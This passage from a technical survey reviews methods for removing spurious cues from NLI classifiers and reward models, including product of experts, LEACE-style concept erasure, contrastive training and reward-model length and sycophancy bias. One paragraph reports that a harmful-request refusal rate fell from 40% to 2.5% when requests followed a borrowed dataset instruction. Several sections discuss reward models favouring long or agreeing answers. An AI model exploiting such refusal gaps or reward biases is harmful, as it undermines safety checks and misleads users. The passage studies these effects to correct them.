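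If this explanation is right, calibrating an overconfident bias-only model should lower the compression of the cue in the main model. A rival explanation is that debiased training gives more weight to hard pairs, such as those with the same words in a different order, and that representing overlap helps the model solve them. Both explanations could be true.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a loosely related result in much larger models. It compared Llama 3 models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. When asked to associate the words "black" and "white" with positive or negative items, the 70-billion-parameter model paired "black" with the negative item 64.1% of the time before this training and 91.4% after it. An analysis of the 8-billion-parameter versions suggested that the trained model represented the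 two words as colours, while the original model represented them as both colours and races.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the activations for these words with ones from a prompt that was explicitly about race. The biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which is still a substantial bias, since 50% would be unbiased. They interpret this to mean that a model has to detect that race is involved before its safeguards can work. The result is analogous to detecting a cue in order to offset it, but the experiment did not test product-of-experts training.

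### When the difference matters

An extractable cue is not a problem in itself if an NLI model is used exactly as trained. The last layer is fixed, so the model should be judged by its behaviour on shifted data, and the task requires information about negation anyway. The probe results are no reason to dismiss a real gain on HANS, but they do undermine one explanation of it, that the model became more robust by discarding the cue.

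The difference matters when someone reuses the representation. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from biographies, using either the original data or data altered to reduce gender bias. They then retrained only the model's last layer on the original, biased data.

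Each bias score below is the correlation, across occupations, between the percentage of women in an occupation and the gap in how often the model recognises women and men in it. "Scrubbed" data contain no first names or gendered words.

| Data for the first training | Compression, gender | Bias score before retraining | Bias score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
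| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by leaving out examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Leaving out examples removed more than half of the measured bias, but most of it came back when the last layer was retrained. Compression for gender was slightly lower in this model than in the ordinary one, so debiasing hadn't made gender more extractable. A reused model can regain its bias if enough information about gender remains, even if debiasing hasn't added to it.

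The bias doesn't always return in full. A second task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training examples cut the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After retraining, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the ordinary model. Compression for gender had fallen from 1.98 to 1.50, so the representation had changed too. Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as a warning sign of superficial debiasing, although it predicted some measures of bias much better than others.

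Work on image classifiers also shows how much the last layer alone can affect predictions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that a network could get every example in its worst group wrong even though the features needed for the right answer could still be read from its representation. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) attributes most of the gain from group DRO, a method that trains for the worst-performing group, to better weighting of features in the last layer. A new last layer can use good features that the old one neglected, and in the same way it can revive a shortcut that debiasing had suppressed.

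Further training of the whole network carries a similar risk. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning fine-tuning favours features that are easier to extract, which would give a cue an advantage if it also correlated with the new reward. Before reusing a debiased NLI model, a developer could freeze all but its last layer, retrain that layer on ordinary MNLI data, and run HANS again. If accuracy on the non-entailed pairs falls back towards that of an ordinary model, the protection was mostly in the last layer, which the new task will replace.

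## Can the biased feature be erased from the representation itself?

If a new last layer can revive a suppressed cue, one precaution is to remove the cue from the representation. Researchers have tried training the encoder against a classifier trained to detect the cue, projecting the cue out of a learned representation, and changing the training loss so that the cue no longer determines which examples get similar representations.

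### Training against an adversary

In adversarial removal, the NLI model's encoder turns the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors, and the main classifier reads both. A second classifier, the adversary, reads only the hypothesis vector and learns to predict the label from it. The encoder's parameters change so as to lower

main loss − λ · adversary's loss,

which rewards an encoder that makes the adversary fail. The usual implementation computes the gradient that would help the adversary and flips its sign before it reaches the encoder.

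Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues applied this to SNLI in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019). They also tried a version that instead pairs some training hypotheses with random premises. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues list both results next to their own, all for InferSent, an older recurrent network.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI test set | Hard SNLI examples |
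|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.24 | 68.91 |
| Adversarial classifier | 83.56 | 66.27 |
| Adversarial data | 78.30 | 55.60 |
| Debiased focal loss | 73.54 | 73.05 |
| Product of experts | 80.35 | 73.69 |

The adversarial classifier lowered accuracy on the hard examples by 2.6 points, while the product raised it by 4.8. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of information that the full model needs, but the adversarially trained model probably still used the hypothesis cues. If its encoder had dropped them, the accuracy gap between the two test sets should have narrowed. Instead, it grew from 15.3 points after ordinary training to 17.3, whereas the product reduced it to 6.7.

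This can happen because an encoder can defeat an adversary by storing a cue in a form that the main classifier can use but this particular adversary hasn't learned to detect. The adversarial figures also come from the original paper rather than a rerun, so a difference of two or three points may partly reflect other training details.

Later work made the problem more tractable by limiting both the predictor and its opponent. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as an adversarial game in which the predictor must be linear and the opponent can only apply a linear transformation of limited rank.

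### Projecting the cue out

Linear methods work on a frozen representation, so they don't need to retrain the encoder. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the cue from the representations.
2. Project the representations onto the classifier's nullspace, which removes the directions it relied on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

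One round of INLP is not enough because several directions can each carry part of the cue, but every round also removes unrelated information. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than majority guessing.

A better-chosen direction makes most of these rounds unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection based on the mean vectors of the two groups. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on WEAT, a test for stereotyped word associations, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that it removes subtler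 forms of bias.

Belrose and colleagues proved that a cue z is hidden from linear probes if and only if all its groups have the same mean representation, or equivalently, z has zero covariance with every coordinate of the representation. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear probe's average loss is never lower than it would be if every representation were replaced by its group's mean. If the groups have the same mean, the replaced representations are all identical, so the probe can do no better than a constant prediction.

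Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), does this with one formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean representation. W whitens the data, so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the directions in the whitened space that covary with z. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. No linear probe can then beat a constant prediction of z, and no other linear map with a shift achieves this with a smaller mean squared change to the representation. For a cue with two values, LEACE removes a single direction.

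The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute μ, W and P, so new data may still contain a weak linear trace of the cue.

### A small example

Suppose the label y and the biased feature z are each +1 or −1, both values are equally common, and y and z agree 80% of the time. The representation is the pair (y, z). The covariance between y and z is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and LEACE turns (y, z) into (y − 0.6z, 0). It sets the second coordinate to zero and removes the part of the first that can be predicted linearly from z.

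| y | z | Share of examples | y − 0.6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| −1 | +1 | 10% | −1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | −0.4 |

The remaining value averages 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0 when z is +1, and it also averages 0 when z is −1. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy therefore gives each value of z a probability of 50%. The sign of the remaining value still determines y exactly.

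A nonlinear probe can recover z perfectly, though, because the value's sign gives y and its size shows whether z equals y (0.4) or not (1.6). Even a cut-off at zero matches z 80% of the time, because y and z agree that often. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns the loss rather than the number of correct guesses. The 20% of guesses that are wrong occur at values four times as far from zero, which cancels the benefit of the correct ones.

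If the representation instead holds only y, its covariance with z is still 0.6, so LEACE has to remove y and nothing is left. How much label information LEACE removes therefore depends on whether the model stores the cue separately from its evidence for the label. Product-of-experts training can make a cue easier to read from the representation. This might also make the cue easier to erase without losing that evidence, but this is a guess.

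### Hidden overall, visible within each label

The example also shows a problem for debiasing. Among examples with y = +1, the remaining value is 0.4 if z is +1 and 1.6 if z is −1, so a linear probe restricted to these examples recovers z every time. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that if a two-valued label and a two-valued cue are correlated, no representation can hide the cue from linear probes both overall and within each label without also losing all linear information about the label.

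As a result, the cue can still affect predictions. Suppose the first coordinate is noisy evidence g, equal to y plus a random error, instead of y. LEACE leaves g − 0.6z. If g is 0.5, the evidence mildly favours +1, but when z is +1, the score is −0.1 and the prediction is −1. With a last layer trained on this score, predicting the label the cue points to takes stronger evidence than predicting the other one. An overconfident bias-only model has the same effect on the product of experts.

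He, Li and colleagues derived a formula for the loss in performance from erasure, assuming normally distributed scores. Suppose that, among examples with the same z, the score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 90% of the time. With the correlation in this example, erasure lowers that figure to about 70% for pairs in which the positive example has z = +1 and the negative one has z = −1, and raises it to about 98% when these z values are reversed. If z is random in the test data, so that the spurious correlation is gone, the average over all pairs is about 87%, which is slightly worse than a model that uses g alone.

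This may explain an awkward result in Belrose and colleagues' experiments. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between how often the classifier correctly identified each profession for women and for men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. The gap compares women and men in the same profession, whereas LEACE equalises the mean representations of all women and all men.

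He, Li and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which erases the cue within each label instead. It uses the same formula, but P removes the directions in which the cue's groups differ among examples with the same label. Applied to (y, z), TC-LEACE subtracts from z the part that y doesn't predict, which gives (y, 0.6y), whereas LEACE subtracts from y the part that z predicts. The output of TC-LEACE still predicts z 80% of the time, but only because y does. With noisy evidence, TC-LEACE leaves g and a multiple of g, so the last layer no longer favors predictions that go against the cue. If the representation holds only y, TC-LEACE changes nothing.

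SPLINCE, another linear eraser, preserves task information differently but faces the same conflict. It hides the cue from linear classifiers across the whole dataset while keeping the representation's covariance with the label unchanged. By the same proof, the cue must remain linearly readable among examples with at least one of the labels. For a two-valued cue, an unregularised linear classifier retrained to the optimum makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. If the representation holds only y, SPLINCE has no solution.

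So far the evidence for TC-LEACE comes from images, in work on protecting privacy. In one test, He, Li and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays. The label was a collapsed lung, and the feature to hide was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition and which image classifiers are known to use as a shortcut. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, while keeping tube detection among these patients within a preset margin of its level under LEACE.

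Across pairs of attributes in photos of faces, the benefit was concentrated in the strongly correlated pairs. Trying TC-LEACE on NLI would require training examples labeled for both the task and the cue. Labeling the cue is easy for negation, which a word list can detect, but impossible for a cue nobody has identified.

### Erasure against nonlinear probes

Since a nonlinear probe can recover z in the example, one might train a stronger eraser. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network. At each step, the method uses the network's gradient to move every representation towards the surface where the network gives each value of the cue a 50% probability, then trains another network on the moved representations. If the network is linear, the step reduces to INLP's projection. Unlike INLP, the nonlinear version doesn't reduce the number of dimensions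 the representations occupy.

However, an eraser that defeats one series of networks may still fail against the next. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier erasers built for one kind of nonlinear function failed to generalise to others. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

Even an eraser that blocked every probe would be aiming at the wrong goal for debiasing, because hiding z completely also hides information about the correct label y. If the representation is completely independent of z, predictions made from it must be +1 equally often for both values of z. In the example, the correct label is +1 for 80% of cases with z = +1 and 20% of cases with z = −1. The error rates in the two groups therefore add up to at least 60 percentage points, so average accuracy can't exceed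 70%, whereas the original representation gave y without any errors. In NLI, hiding negation completely would also hide part of the difference between contradictions and other pairs.

### Contrastive training

A different approach is to change which examples the encoder treats as similar. In contrastive training, the loss is low when an example's representation is close to those of chosen "positive" examples and far from those of "negative" ones. Lyu and colleagues choose these so that the cue is a poor guide. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), works like this:

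1. Train TinyBERT as a bias-only model and collect the training examples on which it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6. In most of these the cue is probably misleading.
2. For each example, take as positives the 150 collected examples with the same label whose representations are least similar to its own.
3. Take as a negative the example with a different label that looks most similar to the bias-only model. Repeat this search with the bias-only model's checkpoint from each epoch, because the cues that matter change during training.
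4. Train BERT on a weighted sum of the two losses, with 90% of the weight on ordinary cross-entropy and 10% on the contrastive loss. A queue of stored representations supplies further negatives.

For a contradiction with "not" in the hypothesis, the positives are likely to be contradictions without the word, and the closest negative may be an entailment that contains it. A representation that grouped examples by the presence of "not" would place this example far from its positives and close to that negative, which the loss penalizes.

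The table compares DCT with other methods that use the same bias-only model. Compression measures how easily a probe can read the cue, as in the previous section. "Scrambled" is a test set that changes the order of words.

| Training | Compression, negation (SNLI) | Probe accuracy, negation (MNLI) | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scrambled | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
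| Ordinary | 4.08 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 61.2 | 90.6 | 72.7 | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| Reweighting | 4.17 | 87.1 | 82.6 | 66.2 | 86.4 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 61.6 |
| Product | 4.28 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 67.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 82.2 | 62.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.78 | 89.2 | 84.2 | 64.9 | 90.6 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 59.7 |
| DCT | 2.25 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 68.3 | 90.6 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 63.3 |

DCT has the best score on every challenge set and loses no ordinary accuracy. It also makes each cue harder to read than ordinary training does. But it doesn't erase the cues, since a probe still detects negation in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The compression for overlap on MNLI, 2.79, is well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured in BERT before any fine-tuning. So NLI training with DCT probably still makes overlap easier to read, though less than ordinary training does.

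The advantage over the product on HANS is one point, which could easily be due to the choice of settings. Thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 in the first step gave HANS scores from 64.9% to 68.3%, and Lyu and colleagues used the threshold with the highest score. They also used the numbers of positives and negatives that scored highest on HANS. If they chose these settings by their HANS scores, the result is somewhat inflated.

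They also add the collected examples to the training data. This gives those examples more weight in the ordinary loss, so part of the gain may come from reweighting alone. But most of the seven-point gain depends on the selected examples, because contrastive training without the special selection scored 63.2% on HANS.

### Training a model to be undecided

*FAIRFLOW* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) is based on the idea that a model should not be confident when it lacks the information to decide. The method damages each training example, which can mean deleting the premise, the hypothesis or half the words, shuffling the word order, using only the encoder's first two layers, or setting 90% of the representation to zero. A contrastive loss then pushes predictions for damaged examples towards a uniform distribution over the labels and keeps predictions for intact examples away from it.

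| BERT trained on MNLI | MNLI | Stress tests | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 55.8 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Product, hypothesis only | 83.8 | 57.8 | 66.3 | 80.1 |
| FairFlow, product in place of contrastive loss | 84.8 | 62.3 | 67.5 | 81.0 |
| FairFlow | 84.9 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 81.1 |

FairFlow raised RoBERTa's HANS score from 66.4% to 70.4%, while the product of experts raised it to 69.5%. With GPT-2, FairFlow raised the score from 52.1% to 56.1%, but the product of experts lowered it to 51.1%.

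These scores provide little evidence about erasure because Cheng and Amiri didn't probe the representations, and the loss doesn't require the encoder to drop a cue. A model could detect that the premise is missing and give equal probabilities, but still use "not" as a cue whenever both sentences are present. The damaged examples also pass through separate small networks after the encoder, which could learn to produce equal probabilities whatever the encoder outputs.

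It is also unclear why the method helps on HANS. Each kind of damage on its own raised the score by 8 to 10 points, even deleting the hypothesis, which leaves no overlap between the sentences to learn from. That looks more like a general effect of regularisation than the removal of a particular cue. The gains also look larger because the ordinary model in this comparison scored only 56.2%, 4.5 points lower than the ordinary BERT in the table.

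### Keeping the meaning of a word

Fine-tuning can also damage a representation by making an irrelevant word look relevant. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" in RoBERTa included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed", and the classifier treated "movie" as a negative word.

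Their remedy limits how much fine-tuning can change the pre-trained network. The next table gives accuracy on test reviews with the same correlation as the training data, and on ordinary reviews that contain "book" or "movie".

| Training | Same correlation | Ordinary reviews with the words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 |
| Pre-trained network frozen, only the classifier trained | 89.5 | 77.3 |
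| Penalty for changing the representations of words | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| Penalty for changing the parameters | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Network frozen, trainable prompt vectors added | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on data without the correlation | 94.8 | 95.6 |

All of these methods preserve the original meaning of "movie" in the representation rather than erasing it. That meaning has little to do with whether a review is good, and preserving it stops the word from acquiring a new meaning. The methods don't need a bias-only model or a list of cues. But the test suits them well, because the planted cues were words with a neutral meaning. The gains on NLI could be much smaller, because "not" is already close in meaning to contradiction before fine-tuning, and word overlap isn't the meaning of any word.

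### Remove the feature or correct its influence?

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, like He, Zha and Wang, aim to correct a biased feature's influence on the prediction but keep the feature itself, because the task needs its meaning. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured this influence without a probe by correlating the main model's loss on each example with the bias-only model's loss. They found that both product of experts and debiased focal loss lowered the correlation.

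Erasing information a model needs can substantially worsen its predictions. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which shows that much of the damage can come from how the information is removed. A poor result after adversarial removal is therefore weak evidence that the task needed the cue.

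Lyu and colleagues argue that methods like product-of-experts lose ordinary accuracy because they only adjust how strongly the model connects a cue with a label, whereas DCT makes the cues harder to extract from the representation without losing any. Confidence regularisation weakens this explanation, because it kept its ordinary accuracy on MNLI and SNLI while making the cues easier to extract than any other method did. The results do show that making a cue harder to extract needn't reduce accuracy, but they can't show that removing it would be harmless, since DCT leaves most of the cue information in place.

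Where the removal happens may explain part of the disagreement. InferSent encodes each sentence separately, so an adversary that removes "not" from the hypothesis vector does so before the model has compared the hypothesis with the premise, when the word is still needed. BERT encodes both sentences together and has already compared them by its last layer, so the final vector, which DCT acts on, only has to carry the conclusion. If this is right, erasing negation from BERT's final vector within each label should do little harm to an NLI model. It would do more harm if someone later reused the vector for a task that depends on negation, such as finding the symptoms that a medical note rules out, because a new last layer couldn't recover the information.

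## Do these methods carry over to large generative models and reward models?

Most of the debiasing results come from BERT-sized classifiers that choose between two or three labels. Large generative models are trained on far more text and generate their answers word by word, so they may not have the same problem. If they do, a product of experts may not fix it. Reward models are the closest match to these classifiers. They compare pairs of answers and often give the longer one a higher score.

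### Shortcuts in larger models

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether language models associate a topic with a particular sentence template, meaning a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share a template, so a model that answers "France" to both may be responding to the template rather than the meaning.

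For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each subject had its own template, but the wording was equally neutral across subjects, so only the template's structure indicated the subject. At test time, each fact appeared in either its own subject's template or another subject's. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' accuracy in percent, with results for the subject's own template before the slash and for another subject's template after it.

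| Test wording | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words that fit the template | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

With the wrong template, accuracy on the training wording dropped by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. With the right template, antonyms barely changed accuracy, but random words lowered it to 24% or less, so structure alone wasn't enough. The setup also favours the shortcut, because the training data never showed a template occurring with another subject.

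The evidence on released models is weaker. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, Shaib and colleagues rephrased the instructions with synonyms. GPT-4o's accuracy was 44% with templates classed as in-domain for an example and 21% with the others. Llama-4-Maverick's was 84% and 81%. But a template was classed as in-domain if the model had answered the example correctly with the template's original wording, so any model sensitive to wording would do worse on the other templates, whether or not it had linked them to a subject. GPT-4o's four in-domain scores on e-SNLI are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests a very small sample.

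OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the request followed an instruction taken from a reasoning dataset that contains no refusals. Using a maths instruction instead raised the rate to 48%, so an instruction from another subject doesn't always reduce refusals.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they don't know whether either model trained on the datasets in question. They tested no reasoning models, and both GPT-4o and Llama 4 are now old. We therefore don't know how much the newest models rely on structure, let alone on the word overlap and negation cues that NLI classifiers learn.

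### Adding rewards multiplies probabilities

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and developers then use its rewards to train a language model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is preferred is usually given by the Bradley-Terry model, p = σ(r₁ − r₂). The odds, p / (1 − p), are e^(r₁ − r₂).

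People often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, so a reward model may learn that length itself is good. Suppose a bias-only model looks only at length. It gives the answers rewards s₁ and s₂, and so gives the first answer a probability b = σ(s₁ − s₂). Adding the two models' rewards gives odds of

e^((r₁ + s₁) − (r₂ + s₂)) = e^(r₁ − r₂) · e^(s₁ − s₂).

The odds multiply, so the combined probability is

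c = pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − b)).

This is exactly a product of experts with two labels, "first answer better" and "second answer better".

If the main model gives the first answer a probability of 0.6 and the length model gives it 0.8, the odds are 1.5 and 4. Their product is 6, so the combined probability c is 6/7, or about 0.86. If people preferred the first answer, the gradient on the main model's reward difference has size 0.14, compared with 0.40 in ordinary training. If they preferred the second, it has size 0.86 instead of 0.60. Discarding the length model after training means leaving out s.

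### The first test on length

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied a product of experts to reward models with 7 billion parameters. Their bias-only expert was a 560-million-parameter version of the language model BLOOMZ, trained with a higher learning rate. They added random noise to its word vectors, which obscured the meaning of the text but left its length unchanged. They trained the two experts together, then used only the main expert to supply rewards when training the language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

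The formula in their paper applies a softmax to the sum of the two rewards' logarithms, rather than just adding the rewards as described above. But rewards can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. If the softmax runs over the two answers, the combined rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1 and the predicted preference can't exceed σ(1), or about 73%. The code may well differ from the formula.

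The table gives the average length of answers to prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Language model | Before PPO | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |

For each model, the product prevented a little over half of the lengthening. The correlation between reward and length also fell, from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. In a small comparison of Alpaca's answers by human judges, the product version scored 57.5% against ordinary PPO and 54.2% against the model before PPO, with ties counted as half a win. Ordinary PPO may therefore have made the answers slightly worse.

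It is unclear what the bias-only expert learned. In the BLOOMZ experiments, it predicted about 66.7% of human preferences correctly, compared with 66.9% for an ordinary reward model. A small network with noisy input can still learn things other than length, so this expert may have learned part of what makes an answer good. A model that received only the lengths of the two answers would have allowed a cleaner test.

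### Later work on reward models

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, reran a product of experts as a baseline on 8-billion-parameter models. Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier to tell from the reward model's representation which answer is longer, and penalises the reward model for containing that information. They used each reward model to train two language models with PPO and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks, including maths, reading and coding. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average was 63.3% with an ordinary reward model, 63.1% with the product and 66.2% with DIR. For a Llama 3 model without earlier preference training, the averages were 56.9%, 57.9% and 59.3%, in the same order.

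These benchmarks measure general ability, so the product could have reduced length bias without raising the scores much. Li and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by adding "Yes, you are right." to some of the training answers. They left the product out of this test because they regard it as a method for length bias, although a bias-only model that detects only that phrase would have been easy to build.

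In their training data, the preferred examples averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, but an ordinary reward model trained on them still gave higher rewards to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.53. A bias-only model fitted to the lengths in these pairs would probably learn that shorter is better, and product-of-experts training would then push the main model towards longer answers. The preference for length may have come from the pre-trained network, or from a real link between length and quality in the test answers. In either case, a bias-only model trained on the preference data wouldn't capture it.

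Attempts to remove length bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using correct answers of about 171 words and wordier versions of about 477. A reward model should prefer the correct answer to a wrong one equally often at either length. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was the usual length, but usually chose the wordy version over a wrong answer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. An overconfident length model in a product of experts would cause the same error.

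Fein and colleagues reduced the bias in both directions by projecting a single direction out of the reward model's last hidden layer, without retraining. Similar projections helped with answer position and with a bias against expressions of uncertainty, but were much less effective for sycophancy and for preferences between the writing styles of different language models. A product of experts might do better on those two because it doesn't require a bias to lie along one direction. For sycophancy, though, somebody would first have to build a bias-only model that doesn't also learn when the user is right.

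Reward models usually compute a reward as a weighted sum of the entries in the last hidden layer. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only those weights. For each of several named attributes, such as length and confidence, it finds the direction along which the hidden layer varies with that attribute and reduces the weights along that direction. It uses the largest correction that keeps the loss of accuracy on held-out preferences within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, it selects the attributes that most affect the rewards, using answers but no preference labels.

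Across five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, combining several edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, a test of bias, from 52.5% to 60.8%. The gain was 18 points on a set of pairs in which style conflicts with the human preference. Four of the five original models scored below 50% on these pairs, and one of those four scored only 20%. Overcorrecting for the bias would also raise accuracy on these pairs, as it would on the non-entailed half of HANS.

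### Separating the causes of a preference

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate the unbiased content of a text, then train the reward model on that alone. It assumes that hidden variables generate each prompt and answer. Some of these variables, Z_S, depend on a biased feature S, such as length, while the others, Z_C, are independent of S.

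Their first theorem covers the case where S is known. It assumes that the text determines all the hidden variables, and that S affects Z_S enough that the probability of any event involving Z_S differs between at least two values of S. Under these assumptions, a model of this form that exactly reproduces the joint distribution of text and S recovers Z_C up to an invertible transformation, so the recovered variable keeps all the information in Z_C and adds none from Z_S.

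The definition of Z_C is a problem because it excludes anything that depends on length. If more informative answers tend to be longer, informativeness belongs to Z_S, and the reward model never receives it. Completely erasing a cue from a representation also removes useful information correlated with that cue.

The second theorem covers the case where S is unknown but there are several annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, and that the variables and the annotators' weights vary enough. The data then identify the variables that all the annotators use. These are the unbiased ones only if every annotator uses all of Z_C and no spurious variable influences all the annotators. For example, if all the annotators like longer answers, the method can't distinguish length from a genuine preference.

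The experiments with text use a known S and small networks, BERT and GPT-2. In the first experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared mostly in preferred answers during training. In the second, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy as the strength of these links changed in the test data. The invariance penalty, an earlier method, discourages rewards from depending on the biased feature.

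| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Trained on the estimated Z_C | 63% | 60% |
| Random rewards | 49% | 49% |

On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on the estimates of both Z_C and Z_S scored 55%, so 24 of the 29 points gained don't depend on separating the variables. On synthetic data, where the true variables are known, the estimates matched them well but not perfectly, with an average R² of 0.83. Ng and colleagues did not test length bias or try the method for an unknown S.

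### Subtracting what the background predicts

Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, work with generative models that read both images and text, and use them to classify posts by sentiment or sarcasm. In their sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often go with the sarcastic label. For each post, they prepare one version that contains only background text and another that contains only the background of the image. They run the model on all three and compute

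p̃ = p₀ − α · p_i − β · p_t,

where p₀ is the prediction from the full post, and p_i and p_t are the predictions from the image background and the text background. They choose α and β on validation data.

The choice of α can change the prediction. Suppose the model gives "sarcastic" a probability of 70% for the full post and 80% for the image background alone, and β is 0. With α = 0.5, the scores are 0.30 for sarcastic and 0.20 for not sarcastic. With α = 1, they are −0.10 and 0.10, so the prediction changes to not sarcastic.

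A second version of the method also changes the training. It has a general expert and two debiasing experts, one for images and one for text. The debiasing experts also learn to give the wrong label when they receive only background. A router decides which experts to combine for each post. With Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, the F1 score for sarcasm rose from 85.5 after ordinary fine-tuning to 86.2 with subtraction and 87.2 with the experts. Both methods need about three times as much computation per post as the ordinary model. The scores come from the dataset's own test set, so they don't show how well the models would perform if the cues changed.

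The router seldom detects that a post needs debiasing. It sent 93% of posts to the general expert alone, and in each category it correctly identified only 6% to 13% of the posts that needed a correction. With an ideal router, the F1 score would be 91.6, but that isn't a realistic target because the ideal router chooses experts by checking which predictions favour the correct label.

### Products during generation

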